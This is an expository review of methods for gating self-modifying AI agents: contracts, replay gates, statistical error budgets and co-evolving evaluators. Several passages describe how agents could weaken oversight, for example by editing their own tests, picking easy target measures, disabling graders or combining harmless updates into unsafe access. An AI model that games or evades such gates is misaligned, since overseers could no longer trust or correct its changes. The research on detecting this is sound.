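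An observer first checks that the contract describes the incumbent correctly. The contract is then frozen, so whoever builds the mechanism cannot adjust the expectations to fit the result. Let o⁻(x) be the old behaviour on an input x, and o⁺(x) the intended new behaviour. The checks are:

- the incumbent produces o⁻(x);
- the candidate with the mechanism switched off also produces o⁻(x);
- the candidate with the mechanism switched on produces o⁺(x).

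The check with the mechanism off is easy to overlook, but it can catch code that alters the agent even when the feature is disabled. This matters if the airline plans to roll back changes by turning the feature off.

This is a careful design, but there is little evidence of how much it catches. Wang and colleagues publish two worked examples, one for each of the main models, and in both, these checks are recorded as "not run". The system instead judged the mechanisms by the total pass rate on 100 difficult terminal tasks, with four attempts at each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gate based on the total pass rate can keep a change that breaks tasks the agent used to solve every time, as long as the change gains more successful attempts on other tasks than it loses.

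With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system added four mechanisms that require better evidence before the agent can declare a task finished. The pass rate rose from 56.8% to 64.0%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the fourth mechanism. On a separate benchmark of 89 tasks that the system had not used to guide its changes, the pass rate rose from 72.2% to 79.5% with the first three mechanisms, then fell to 75.3% with the fourth. The decision to keep the fourth also rested on weak evidence. The version with it passed 239 of 400 attempts, compared with 230 for the version it replaced, but a later run of the same code passed 256, a larger difference than the gain that had justified the change.

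Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Improver*, extend the contract to list the behaviours that a change must preserve and the results that would refute the idea behind it. A separate judge with a fixed rubric decides whether to adopt the change. They tested the method on an agent that estimates the stage of stomach cancer and the patient's survival. When the task was to tell whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, three rival methods raised the agent's accuracy score by 2.0 to 4.6 points on the 120 patients used for development, but lowered it by 1.9 to 3.3 points on new patients. The method with contracts raised the score by 3.5 points on the development patients and 2.6 on new ones.

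The contracts may not explain the agent's improvement on new patients, because the researchers never tested the rest of the method without them. The agent also started from a lower score on these patients, 65.7 against 68.1 for the rival methods, and finished at 68.3, about where the rivals began. The rivals' losses are more informative, because they show that a method can improve steadily on a fixed set of cases while getting worse on other patients.

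### Repairs that break something else

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* measures how often a successful repair does damage. Its system scores an agent's work after every turn. When the scores stall or drop and a closer check confirms a failure, the system saves the session. The agent can then write itself a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule applies provisionally while the gate tests it.

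The gate replays at most three saved sessions with the same kind of failure and at most two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on certain measures. All measures, such as task completion and correct use of tools, run from 0 to 1. Let Δ be the score in the replay minus the original score. The gate accepts a rule if

- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the targeted measure in at least one failure case, and
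- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case.

A loss overrides any gain. A rule that raises the targeted measure by 0.30 still fails if another measure drops by 0.05.

Replay accepted 420 of 803 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 did not fix the failure that had prompted them. The other 211 fixed it but broke something that had worked before. This means that a third of the 631 rules that fixed their own failure broke something else within the few cases examined. A gate that checked only for the fix would have accepted those 211 rules.

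The true rate of damage could be lower or higher. Agents behave somewhat randomly, and the gate compares several measures in up to five sessions, any of which could fall by 0.05 by chance. The researchers did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result, so some of the 211 may be false alarms. The gate may also miss damage, because it checks only two protected cases and doesn't choose them for their relevance to the new rule. Both cases come from a collection that includes only sessions with a confirmed failure.

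It is less certain that the gate made the agents better. The researchers compared agents with and without the whole harness in 16 pairings of model and task set, and the average score was higher with the harness in all 16. Only two of the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero. Sixteen results in the same direction are hard to attribute to luck, although the pairings share models and tasks. However, the harness also gave the agents feedback and extra turns, and spending rose by 72%. The researchers did not isolate the gate's effect by running a version that accepted every rule immediately.

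About two-thirds of the 2,306 proposed rules never went through a decisive replay. For these, the system monitored the next three sessions and accepted the rule if the failure disappeared or became rarer. This fallback has no protected cases, so it cannot detect side effects. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impractical, the system rejected no rules. A developer who relies on a contract should therefore check how often the system skips testing the protected cases.

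### Changes that pass one by one and fail together

Even a perfect test of each change could miss a problem that appears only after several changes. In one run of the Self-Healing Harness, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna worked through AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In the first quarter of the tasks, it scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without the harness, but in the last quarter it scored 0.016 lower. By then, the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and each had passed the gate.

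The rules may have given conflicting advice, or their number may have distracted the model, and the data don't show which. This was the clearest decline among five runs with detailed records, three of which showed an upward trend, so it demonstrates a risk more than a general tendency. The system had a second guard that replayed all of its saved sessions under the complete set of rules. That guard would have missed this decline because it tested only saved failures, it checked for a drop of 0.05 in a single case when the real loss was small and spread over many tasks, and a replay may not reproduce the clutter of a live session.

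Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they tested parts of their evolved harness separately. On the 30 hardest tasks, the new memory alone scored 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the complete harness. Several of the new parts prompted the agent to recheck its work, and together they used up its time on long tasks.

Changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system whose authorised group may use any bank account in its records. One update adds Bob to the group, which is harmless while no account is on file. Another adds an account, which is harmless while Bob is outside the group. After both updates, Bob can use the account.

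To find out whether ordinary self-improvement produces such cases, they combined updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, without designing any of them as an attack. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent stayed safe and useful in the first three conditions. They then tested triples the same way, requiring every single update and every pair to be safe.

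| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates differ so much between benchmarks that none predicts how often an airline would encounter the problem. The 18 unsafe triples matter more for designing a contract, because testing every pair of updates would have missed all of them.

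Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with n stored items of each of three kinds has 3n² + n³ combinations of items of different kinds, which is 1,300 for ten items of each kind and 9,200 for twenty. An external evaluation platform has just as many to test. Both the platform and the developer can test the assembled agent on realistic tasks, but this catches only the interactions that those tasks trigger. Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the agent in use and check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. This left unsafe results in at most 1.27% of cases and required checks on 20–34% of actions. The monitor relies partly on a language model to predict which combinations need checking, so it may miss kinds of interaction that the model doesn't recognise.

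### How much a small set of tests can detect

When a system rewrites its own code, short automatic tests can show whether the code still behaves as before. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates such tests from the existing code. It asks a language model for many sets of tests and looks for those that run most lines of the code and detect most of the small faults the program plants there. Among equally good sets, it chooses the smallest.

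The method was tested on eight parts of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.4 wrote revisions of each part for typical purposes, such as speed or robustness. Two people checked the revisions, which left 217 that changed the code's behaviour and 253 that preserved it. The project's own tests rejected 25.3% of the revisions that changed behaviour, and the generated tests rejected 59.9%. The generated tests also wrongly rejected ten of the 253 revisions that preserved behaviour (4.0%), whereas the project's tests rejected none. Deciding whether to accept a revision took 3.5 seconds on average and needed no language model.

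For revisions meant to leave behaviour unchanged, the two error rates therefore add up to about 0.44 with the generated tests and 0.75 with the project's own. The improvement was largest in code that processes messages. Detection rose from 5.7% to 60.0% in the part that turns messages into plain text for display. The project's tests check that each part does its main job, while the generated tests also detect a changed default value or separator. The weakest result was 41.4%, for the code that marks which text the model provider should store for reuse.

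Four in ten changes in behaviour still got through. These tests also have a more basic limitation, which is that they don't distinguish improvements from faults. If the airline generated tests from its current agent, an agent following the new confirmation rule would fail them, because the current agent cancels bookings without asking. Any existing faults would pass. The tests suit a rewrite meant to make the code faster or tidier without changing what it does. For a deliberate change in behaviour, somebody has to decide which old tests no longer apply. If the agent decides, it is again editing its own tests, with the risks described earlier.

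### Who controls the gate

All of these tests are internal because one research group ran the agent, the tests and the gate. But none of the systems simply let an agent approve its own work.

| Study | Who proposes the change | What supplies the evidence | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | An AI agent, with predictions | Benchmark tasks and a grader that the agent cannot edit | A fixed procedure that compares results with predictions |
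| Yang and colleagues | An AI agent, with predictions | The benchmark's grader | A fixed formula that penalises losses |
| Wang and colleagues | AI agents | The benchmark's grader, with optional behaviour checks | A controller that compares total pass rates |
| Chen and colleagues | An AI system that edits the medical agent | Results for development patients | A separate judge with a fixed rubric |
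| *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* | The agent itself | Saved sessions, scored largely by language models | A program outside the agent's tools |
| Cheng and colleagues | A language model | Tests generated from the old code | A program that runs the tests |

The gates are therefore technically independent to some degree, but none is organisationally independent. Supporters of starting with contracts can say that useful gates existed without an outside organisation. But the experiments don't support letting the agent run the contract itself, because nobody tested that. In this respect, they are closer to SEAL's sealed audit than to a self-score.

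The separation is also incomplete in places. In the Self-Healing Harness, the agent cannot edit the gate or the saved sessions, but when no direct measure of success is available, the agent's rule can name the measure on which the rule must improve. An agent could choose an easy target, although the rule would still have to avoid losses on the other measures. The researchers assume that the agent isn't trying to evade the gate. Lin and colleagues guard against some forms of evasion by preventing the rewriting agent from disabling the grader, switching to another model or giving itself a larger reasoning budget.

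### Contracts as a place to start

A developer can write a contract as soon as a failure occurs, using a record of the failure and some examples of work that went well. The contract tests for something specific that a general benchmark might never cover. Running it can also be quick, at least for code, as the 3.5-second decisions show. Replaying whole sessions takes longer, and the Self-Healing Harness took between 1.7 and 7 times as long as the plain agent to finish its tasks.

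Contracts also produce information that a platform's designers would need. In 33% of the 4,582 failed runs that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent had never successfully built the project, and in 13% its edits had blocked the grader's tests. Code that failed to compile made up 70% of the automatically detected defects in C++ but less than 10% in Go, so a designer who had seen only one language would have chosen the wrong tests for the other. The lists of missed predictions and unexpected losses are useful too, because they reveal effects that the contract's author had not considered.

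Internal testing contracts are built from failures that a person or program has noticed, so they can miss others. The method of Wang and colleagues learns from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it learns nothing from tasks that the agent always fails. The airline would hear from a customer whose booking disappeared, but perhaps not from one whose refund was ten euros too small. If such errors never enter the records, every new version can pass the contract while the refunds get worse.

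Asking the agent to think of more side effects is unlikely to close this gap, because Lin and colleagues' agent predicted one loss in nine. The airline would do better to draw the protected cases from a random sample of ordinary conversations, including those that nobody complained about, and to check the refund amounts against the fare rules. It could test the complete agent on that sample after every few changes, which might also reveal slow declines like the one in AppWorld. None of this requires another organisation, but the airline would need staff who look for errors that no customer has reported.

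More tasks of the kind already in the contract would not have exposed the C++ agent's rule against writing tests, because on every task, including the held-back ones, the grader penalised any agent that broke that rule. To catch such a mistake, a developer needs an evaluator that defines success differently, for example by asking programmers whether they would accept the finished repair. Another team in the company or an outside body could provide one.

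## How much testing does a reliable decision need, and what does it cost?

Whoever evaluates a change has to decide how many tests to run. Running more tests makes a worse version less likely to score higher by luck, but tests take time and money, and a strict test also rejects some real improvements. These tradeoffs affect whether the airline should wait for a large evaluation platform or start with its 100 test chats.

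### Changing only after a proof

The Gödel machine, whose proofs the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced with benchmark scores, would not rely on test results at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the utility (the quantity to maximise, such as total future reward). The searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

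utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present program

The current program would keep looking for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better one later. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, even the proof searcher, because the proof covers all later consequences of the rewrite. So in principle, a system could judge its own changes without an outside evaluator if the designer's axioms describe the world and the goal correctly.

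If a rewrite makes a subroutine twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove the benefit easily, without calculating its exact size. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The axioms may also be too weak, or the proof may need more time or memory than the machine has.

The airline's agent would get stuck much earlier. To prove that its new confirmation rule is an improvement, it would need axioms describing how its language model turns an instruction into a reply and how customers respond. The axioms could handle randomness by including probabilities, but nobody has a good enough model of either the language model or the customers to write them. People adopt unproven changes all the time because the changes did well in tests, and they accept that some will turn out to be mistakes.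 This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either.

### Mistaking luck for improvement

A common rule is to keep a candidate if it scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. A system that applies this rule hundreds of times will keep many candidates that scored higher by chance. Even a test that accepts a useless change only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten useless changes, and a 92% chance of accepting at least one of fifty, if the errors are independent.

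*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect with small language models that answered school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their prompts. The rule compared scores on the same 40 problems every time. Another 120 problems, which the rule never used, tested whether accuracy had risen. When no large improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of these brought no gain on the other 120 problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

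ZayxShawn's alternative gives both versions the same problems, ignores those on which both succeed or both fail, and treats the rest as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate is right (a win), and halves it when only the incumbent is right (a loss). It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins without a loss or ten wins with one loss. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore check the stake after every problem and stop early without raising its error rate.

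In runs where the proposals included one large, real improvement, the betting gate kept only that change. The simpler rule also kept others, and 30–42% of the changes it accepted brought no gain. The betting gate needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early, so better decisions don't always require more testing. But this was an easy case, since the real improvement raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well. When the available gain was only 18 points, the betting gate achieved 14 and the simpler rule achieved all 18, although 17% of the changes the simpler rule accepted were harmful. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so mistakes can still accumulate over a long run.

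### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they revised in 2026, limit the probability of even one bad acceptance over the system's whole life. The developer chooses a total error budget δ, such as 0.05, and the k-th attempt to confirm a change receives the share

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045, and each attempt uses up its share even if it fails. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel.

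Before each attempt, the system can develop and screen candidates on old data by any method. It then freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring method and the test rules before drawing fresh test cases. Both versions run on every case. The candidate goes into use only if it passes a test that a candidate with no real advantage would pass with probability at most αₖ.

The proof of the overall guarantee is short. Call an acceptance bad if the candidate's true average score is no higher than the incumbent's. Whatever happened earlier, the probability of a bad acceptance at attempt k is at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

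P(at least one bad acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

This step doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the guarantee holds even though each candidate depends on earlier decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the system's true score. The scoring method and the kind of cases must stay the same throughout, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will accept any changes.

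The test cases also have to be drawn after the candidate is frozen. Wu and colleagues show that, under this condition, a developer may keep drawing at random from one fixed pool, even if some cases come up again. The result then applies to the average over that pool. Whether it applies to next month's customers depends on how well the pool represents them.

The theorem assumes that the gate works as described, so Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the test code and the record of spent budget in a protected layer that the system may not rewrite. Even a restart must not reset the count of attempts. If the developer changes the evaluator, the old guarantee doesn't cover the new one. The protected layer makes the evaluator technically independent, and the mathematics is the same whether the airline or another organisation maintains it. An outside operator could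 still make the guarantee easier to believe, because a company that quietly restarted the count would void the guarantee without changing any published score.

Honest mistakes in the accounting can also break the guarantee. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) found that one obvious way to divide the budget over an unlimited run uses 1.69 times the intended total.

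### From error rates to numbers of tests

The cost of a test depends mainly on the size of the improvement it must detect. Let μ be the candidate's true gain in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let β be the probability of missing that gain. Wu and colleagues show that a simple paired test is large enough if the number of pairs n satisfies

n > (2/μ²)(√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))²

where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the two square roots are about 1.73 and 1.27, and the square of their sum is about 9. For a gain of 0.10, the factor 2/μ² is 200, so the airline would need about 1,800 pairs. Each pair requires two simulated conversations, one with each version.

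| True gain | One test at α = 0.05 | Tenth attempt (α = 0.05/110) | Hundredth attempt (α = 0.05/10,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,800 pairs | 3,270 pairs | 4,540 pairs |
| 0.02 | 45,000 pairs | 81,700 pairs | 113,500 pairs |

Detecting a gain one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many pairs. Sharing the error budget across attempts adds far fewer, since even the hundredth attempt needs only about two and a half times as many pairs as a single test at 0.05.

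These numbers are enough for one simple test, but they are not a minimum. The formula allows for the greatest possible variation between pairs, while two versions of the same agent often get the same result. Suppose they differ on 20 of every 100 chats, and the new version does better on 15 of those 20. The gain is again 0.10, but an exact test that counts wins and losses would need only about 140 pairs at α = 0.05. The airline's 100 chats are close to that. If the new version did better on only 11 of the 20, the gain would be 0.02 and the test would need about 3,100 pairs, far beyond the contract.

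Small losses are hard to detect for the same reason. If the new instructions spoiled one approved booking in 50, there would still be about a 30% chance that all 60 of the airline's protected chats passed. The airline would need about 150 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It therefore needs many more than 60 cases to find a small loss spread over all of the agent's work, whether it collects them itself or uses an outside platform.

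### What stricter tests achieved

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a numerical integration method that divides an interval into 8 to 64 parts. Each proposal moved the number of parts one or two settings up or down. The score was the share of 36 functions that the method integrated accurately enough, and the researchers knew every setting's true score. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each.

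A gate that used only a quick screening test with eight pairs accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs, and in all of those runs it accepted a harmful one. A second gate retested each promising candidate on up to 1,024 more pairs and accepted no non-improving changes in 2,000 runs. The average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but each run needed 2,848 paired evaluations instead of 320, or 8.9 times as many. The score gain is small for so many avoided errors, probably because later proposals could move the setting back after an error.

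The shared budget did not cause the improvement. A gate that confirmed every candidate at a fixed level of 0.05 also made no errors, reached the same score and used slightly fewer evaluations. When the researchers required greater accuracy from the integration method, the screening test alone also made no errors, and adding confirmation tripled the number of evaluations without changing the final score.

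A second experiment used simulated changes with known effects. About 45% were useful, 30% had no effect and 25% were harmful. Each run offered about 18 useful changes, and each confirmation could use up to 512 noisy observations. The table shows two versions of the experiment, which differed in the size of the larger gains.

| Size of the larger gains | Error level | Runs with a non-improving acceptance | Useful changes accepted per run | Total improvement |
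|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 for each test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Shared budget of 0.05 | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 for each test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Shared budget of 0.05 | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With the smaller gains, the shared budget lost three-quarters of the improvement. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes with no effect, and the more lenient gate accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. Changes with no effect can still be a burden if they accumulate, as the growing list of rules in AppWorld may have been, but the simulation did not model this.

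By the tenth attempt, the strict gate had only a 4.6% chance of accepting a change with a gain of 0.10. Its test was poor at detecting small gains, but no test with 512 observations could have exceeded 14.6% at that error level. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every attempt can use only a fixed number of such observations, a system with a shared budget will eventually stop accepting changes, though the proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when. To keep the system improving, the developer would have to collect more evidence for later attempts. Starting a new budget instead would cancel the original guarantee.

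In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count several improvements from the first version as certified. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, the average gain was more than 2 percentage points over 25 to 30 paired training runs, but the lower confidence limits were far below zero.

### Gains that must pay for losses

A developer who cannot afford to detect every small change might instead ask whether the repairs are large enough to outweigh any damage. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a rule from this idea. Let Z be the share of the work that the incumbent fails, and let L be the part of the overall change in score that comes from that share. Let δ now stand for the largest allowed average change, up or down, on the work that the incumbent does well. Then

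overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

If the agent fails 30% of the time and the allowed change is 0.05, the possible loss on the other 70% of the work is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The gain on failed work must exceed that loss, so the average score on failed work has to rise by nearly 12 percentage points (0.035 / 0.3).

The validation rule requires the measured contribution from failed work to reach a threshold and the measured change on successful work to be no greater than δ. The threshold must be high enough that the gain remains positive after allowing for errors in all the measurements. If the contribution, the failure rate and the change on successful work could each be wrong by 0.02, the threshold would double to about 0.07, and the score on failed work would have to rise by more than 23 points. A repair that would pass on a large platform could therefore fail on a small set of tests because the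 measurements are less precise.

The rule also creates a performance ceiling. It can validate further improvement only while the incumbent's average score is below

1 − (1 − Z)δ − estimation error.

Suppose the score is the share of tasks the agent completes. With δ = 0.05 and perfect measurement, the ceiling is about 95.2%. An agent at that ceiling fails 4.8% of its tasks, so fixing all of those failures would add no more than the loss assumed possible under the rule. With an estimation error of 0.03, the ceiling falls to 92.4%.

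Better candidates may still exist above this ceiling, and a second rule can find some of them by subtracting each candidate's measured losses instead of the full allowance. But the possible gains shrink as u, the remaining gap to a perfect score, gets smaller. In the worst case that Cai and colleagues analyse, the expected number of runs that any reliable procedure needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u. The sample sizes that are enough for their own method grow roughly in proportion to 1/u².

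They also tested how many good candidates a small validation set would miss. A language model produced 288 harness changes for an agent that solved data-science problems from the benchmark DS-1000. When the researchers ran the changes repeatedly on separate tasks, between 26% and 38% met the target, depending on how the model had produced them. The original validation, with 48 tasks for each group of candidates, had passed only two of the 288. Later runs supported the conclusion that one rejected candidate improved performance on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. The validation had estimated a large enough benefit for this candidate, but the estimate was too uncertain for it to pass.

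Validation did not necessarily reject about 90 good changes, because the target allowed an average change of 0.50 on tasks the agent had previously solved, which is far too loose to guarantee an overall gain. The shares that met the target are also uncertain. But the one confirmed miss shows how a careful gate with few tests can stop progress even when the system is producing useful changes.

### When the system grows too flexible

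A system that can learn more complicated patterns needs more data to show that it has learned the right ones. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) measures this capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the system could reproduce every possible set of labels.

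One example is a program that sorts numbers into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree d can produce every labelling of some d + 1 points. Suppose the program raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the available data. Each step looks reasonable, but with no upper limit the program will eventually be able to fit any labels, including wrong ones. A good fit would then be weak evidence that the program will do well on new data.

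Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a system that modifies itself keeps learning guarantees that hold for any source of data if and only if a single limit covers the capacity of everything it can reach through its own changes. They propose a two-gate rule, different from that of Cai and colleagues, that accepts a change only if validation error falls by a set margin and capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. If each accepted change lowers the true error by at least 2 percentage points, a system that starts at 30% error and can get no lower than 10% can accept at most ten changes. In their experiment, a learner with a cap finished with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one without.

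The theorem covers the worst possible data, so a system that exceeds the cap will not necessarily fail. Large neural networks often do well on new data despite having far more capacity than such theorems allow. The three researchers reply that the risk can build up over hundreds of self-made changes. Capacity is hard to measure for an agent made of a language model, tools and memory, so they suggest rough substitutes such as the number of functions in the tool library. The airline could limit its agent's instructions and stored notes in this way, but the theory does not specify what the limit should be.

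### Testing early or late

The time needed for confirmation depends on what the system does. Wu and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network and compared each candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Training three versions took about 70 minutes, while the comparison took about half a minute. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was 11.9 percentage points better, and rejected the second. On images held back until the end, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent, so rejecting it lost very little. One run with two attempts is too little to estimate how often the gate would be wrong, but when testing is this quick compared with training, there is little reason to delay it.

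Sengupta had the opposite experience with SEA, an agent that repairs software. SEA included a gate for harness edits that built on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The gate ran the current and proposed harnesses on the same tasks, and each run involved many steps. One round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta left the gate out of the main coding runs.

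In a separate run on 52 tasks, the gate accepted no edits. The agent still solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in the run without any of SEA's methods. Because the gate had changed nothing, Sengupta attributes the high result to chance. This seven-task difference is larger than the five-task gain that Sengupta credits to the full system with the same model, so a single run of this size is weak evidence for that gain. Sengupta describes the gate as guaranteeing "safety, not progress", but even the safety guarantee is unproven when the agent's edits change the conditions of its own tests. For example, a new instruction might change what customers say next.

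Late testing lets the agent build on bad changes, but with strict early testing the airline loses some useful changes and whatever the agent might have built on them. When Wu and colleagues simulated this loss by making large gains more likely after earlier improvements, the shortfall in total improvement under the strict budget grew from 0.05 to 0.08.

The airline could save money by testing several changes together. If five changes each add 0.02 and their effects simply add up, the formula requires about 1,800 pairs to test the combined gain of 0.10, compared with a total of 225,000 to test the five separately at α = 0.05. But if one of the five lowers the score by 0.02, the combination still gains 0.06 and will probably pass a test with 5,000 pairs. The airline would then adopt the harmful change along with the other four.

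## Can the evaluator be built before anyone knows what to test?

Running more test chats helps the airline only if the chats test the right things. The main objection to building a large platform first is that the airline's agent won't have dealt with many customers yet, so the airline has to guess what will go wrong.

### Tests written too early

The platform's authors might write hundreds of cases about group bookings, then find that the agent rarely handles groups and that most of its mistakes involve consent. Internal contracts avoid some of this waste because they start from failures that have happened. The authors may also make tests too hard or too easy. A test that every version of the agent fails, or that every version passes, cannot help anyone choose between them.

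Even a well-chosen test becomes less useful as the system improves. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems score close to the highest level observed and their scores are no longer statistically distinguishable. Suppose the airline's current agent passes 99% of its test chats. Even a perfect candidate would then need about 670 chats to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement at α = 0.05. On a harder test that the current agent passes half the time, it would need about 12. Public benchmarks lose their usefulness in the same way. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it. The paper adds that developers may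 also omit a benchmark for reasons of cost or strategy.

A developer can replace the tests as the system improves. But if the system helps create the new tests, its score may rise because the tests became easier. Several research groups tried to solve this problem in 2026.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let evaluators improve together with the agents they judge. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains an agent that does a task, such as writing a research paper, an evaluator that judges such work, and another agent that edits the workspace's code. The search runs as follows:

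1. The program freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch. Only this evaluator's verdicts on the papers count until the epoch ends.
2. During the epoch, the program either tests an existing agent or picks a parent, whose workspace the editing agent copies and changes.
3. Meanwhile, the program tests rival evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For papers, the anchor consists of human decisions to accept or reject.
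4. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator if it does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the old evaluator.
5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the next epoch begins.

The choice of parents follows the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by its descendants' results. Suppose one agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 40, while another solved 6 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 40. The pooled success rates are 68% and 40%, so the first agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent, even though it solved fewer tasks itself. This credits edits whose benefits appear only after several generations.

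The method compares evaluators using a lower estimate that their true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability, rather than their share of correct verdicts. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can lower that score by at most 6 points.

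Erasing the old scores mattered because in a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence. But erasure means the new evaluator must score old work again. To limit this rescoring, the program doubles the interval between possible replacements each time. A run of 12,288 evaluations therefore has 14 opportunities for replacement, and the total rescoring stays below twice the number of evaluations.

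The agents can edit almost everything in their workspaces, including the evaluators' instructions and code, but not the anchor or the program that runs the comparison. The anchor and that program are technically independent but not organisationally independent, because the same researchers ran everything.

### What the changing evaluators achieved

The main comparison was with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. The table shows the best agent from each search. In the second row, the search with changing evaluators was no more expensive than the one with fixed evaluators.

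| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | Share of 28 held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Programming (Polyglot) | Share of 166 held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing research papers | Acceptance rate from four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing olympiad proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

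The coding gains are two more tasks out of 28 and three more out of 166, too few to show a reliable advantage. For proofs, a hand-designed prover scored 4.07. One of the three graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the winner scored 4.03, the hand-designed prover 4.08 and the fixed-evaluator prover 3.60.

The gain in paper writing is larger and holds up under a similar check. Without the reviewer that evolved in the same search, the average acceptance rates are about 44% and 26%. But no person read the papers, and the reviewers had very different standards. One accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%. The writer learned to satisfy a range of automated reviewers, but its science may not have improved.

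The records from DeepSWE cast doubt on how much the evaluators contributed to its results. The search used seven successive code reviewers after the initial one, and all but the last accepted more than 80% of the faulty patches they saw. On 337 patches that the last reviewer and an earlier one both judged, the earlier reviewers accepted 89% of the working patches and 85% of the faulty ones. Their two error rates add up to 0.96, while random decisions would give 1. The last reviewer accepted 47% and 19%, which lowers the sum to 0.72. However, the search produced its best coder after only three replacements, when the reviewers still accepted nearly everything, so better verdicts can hardly explain that coder's success. More likely, edits made for one role also helped the other, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that the coder and reviewer share.

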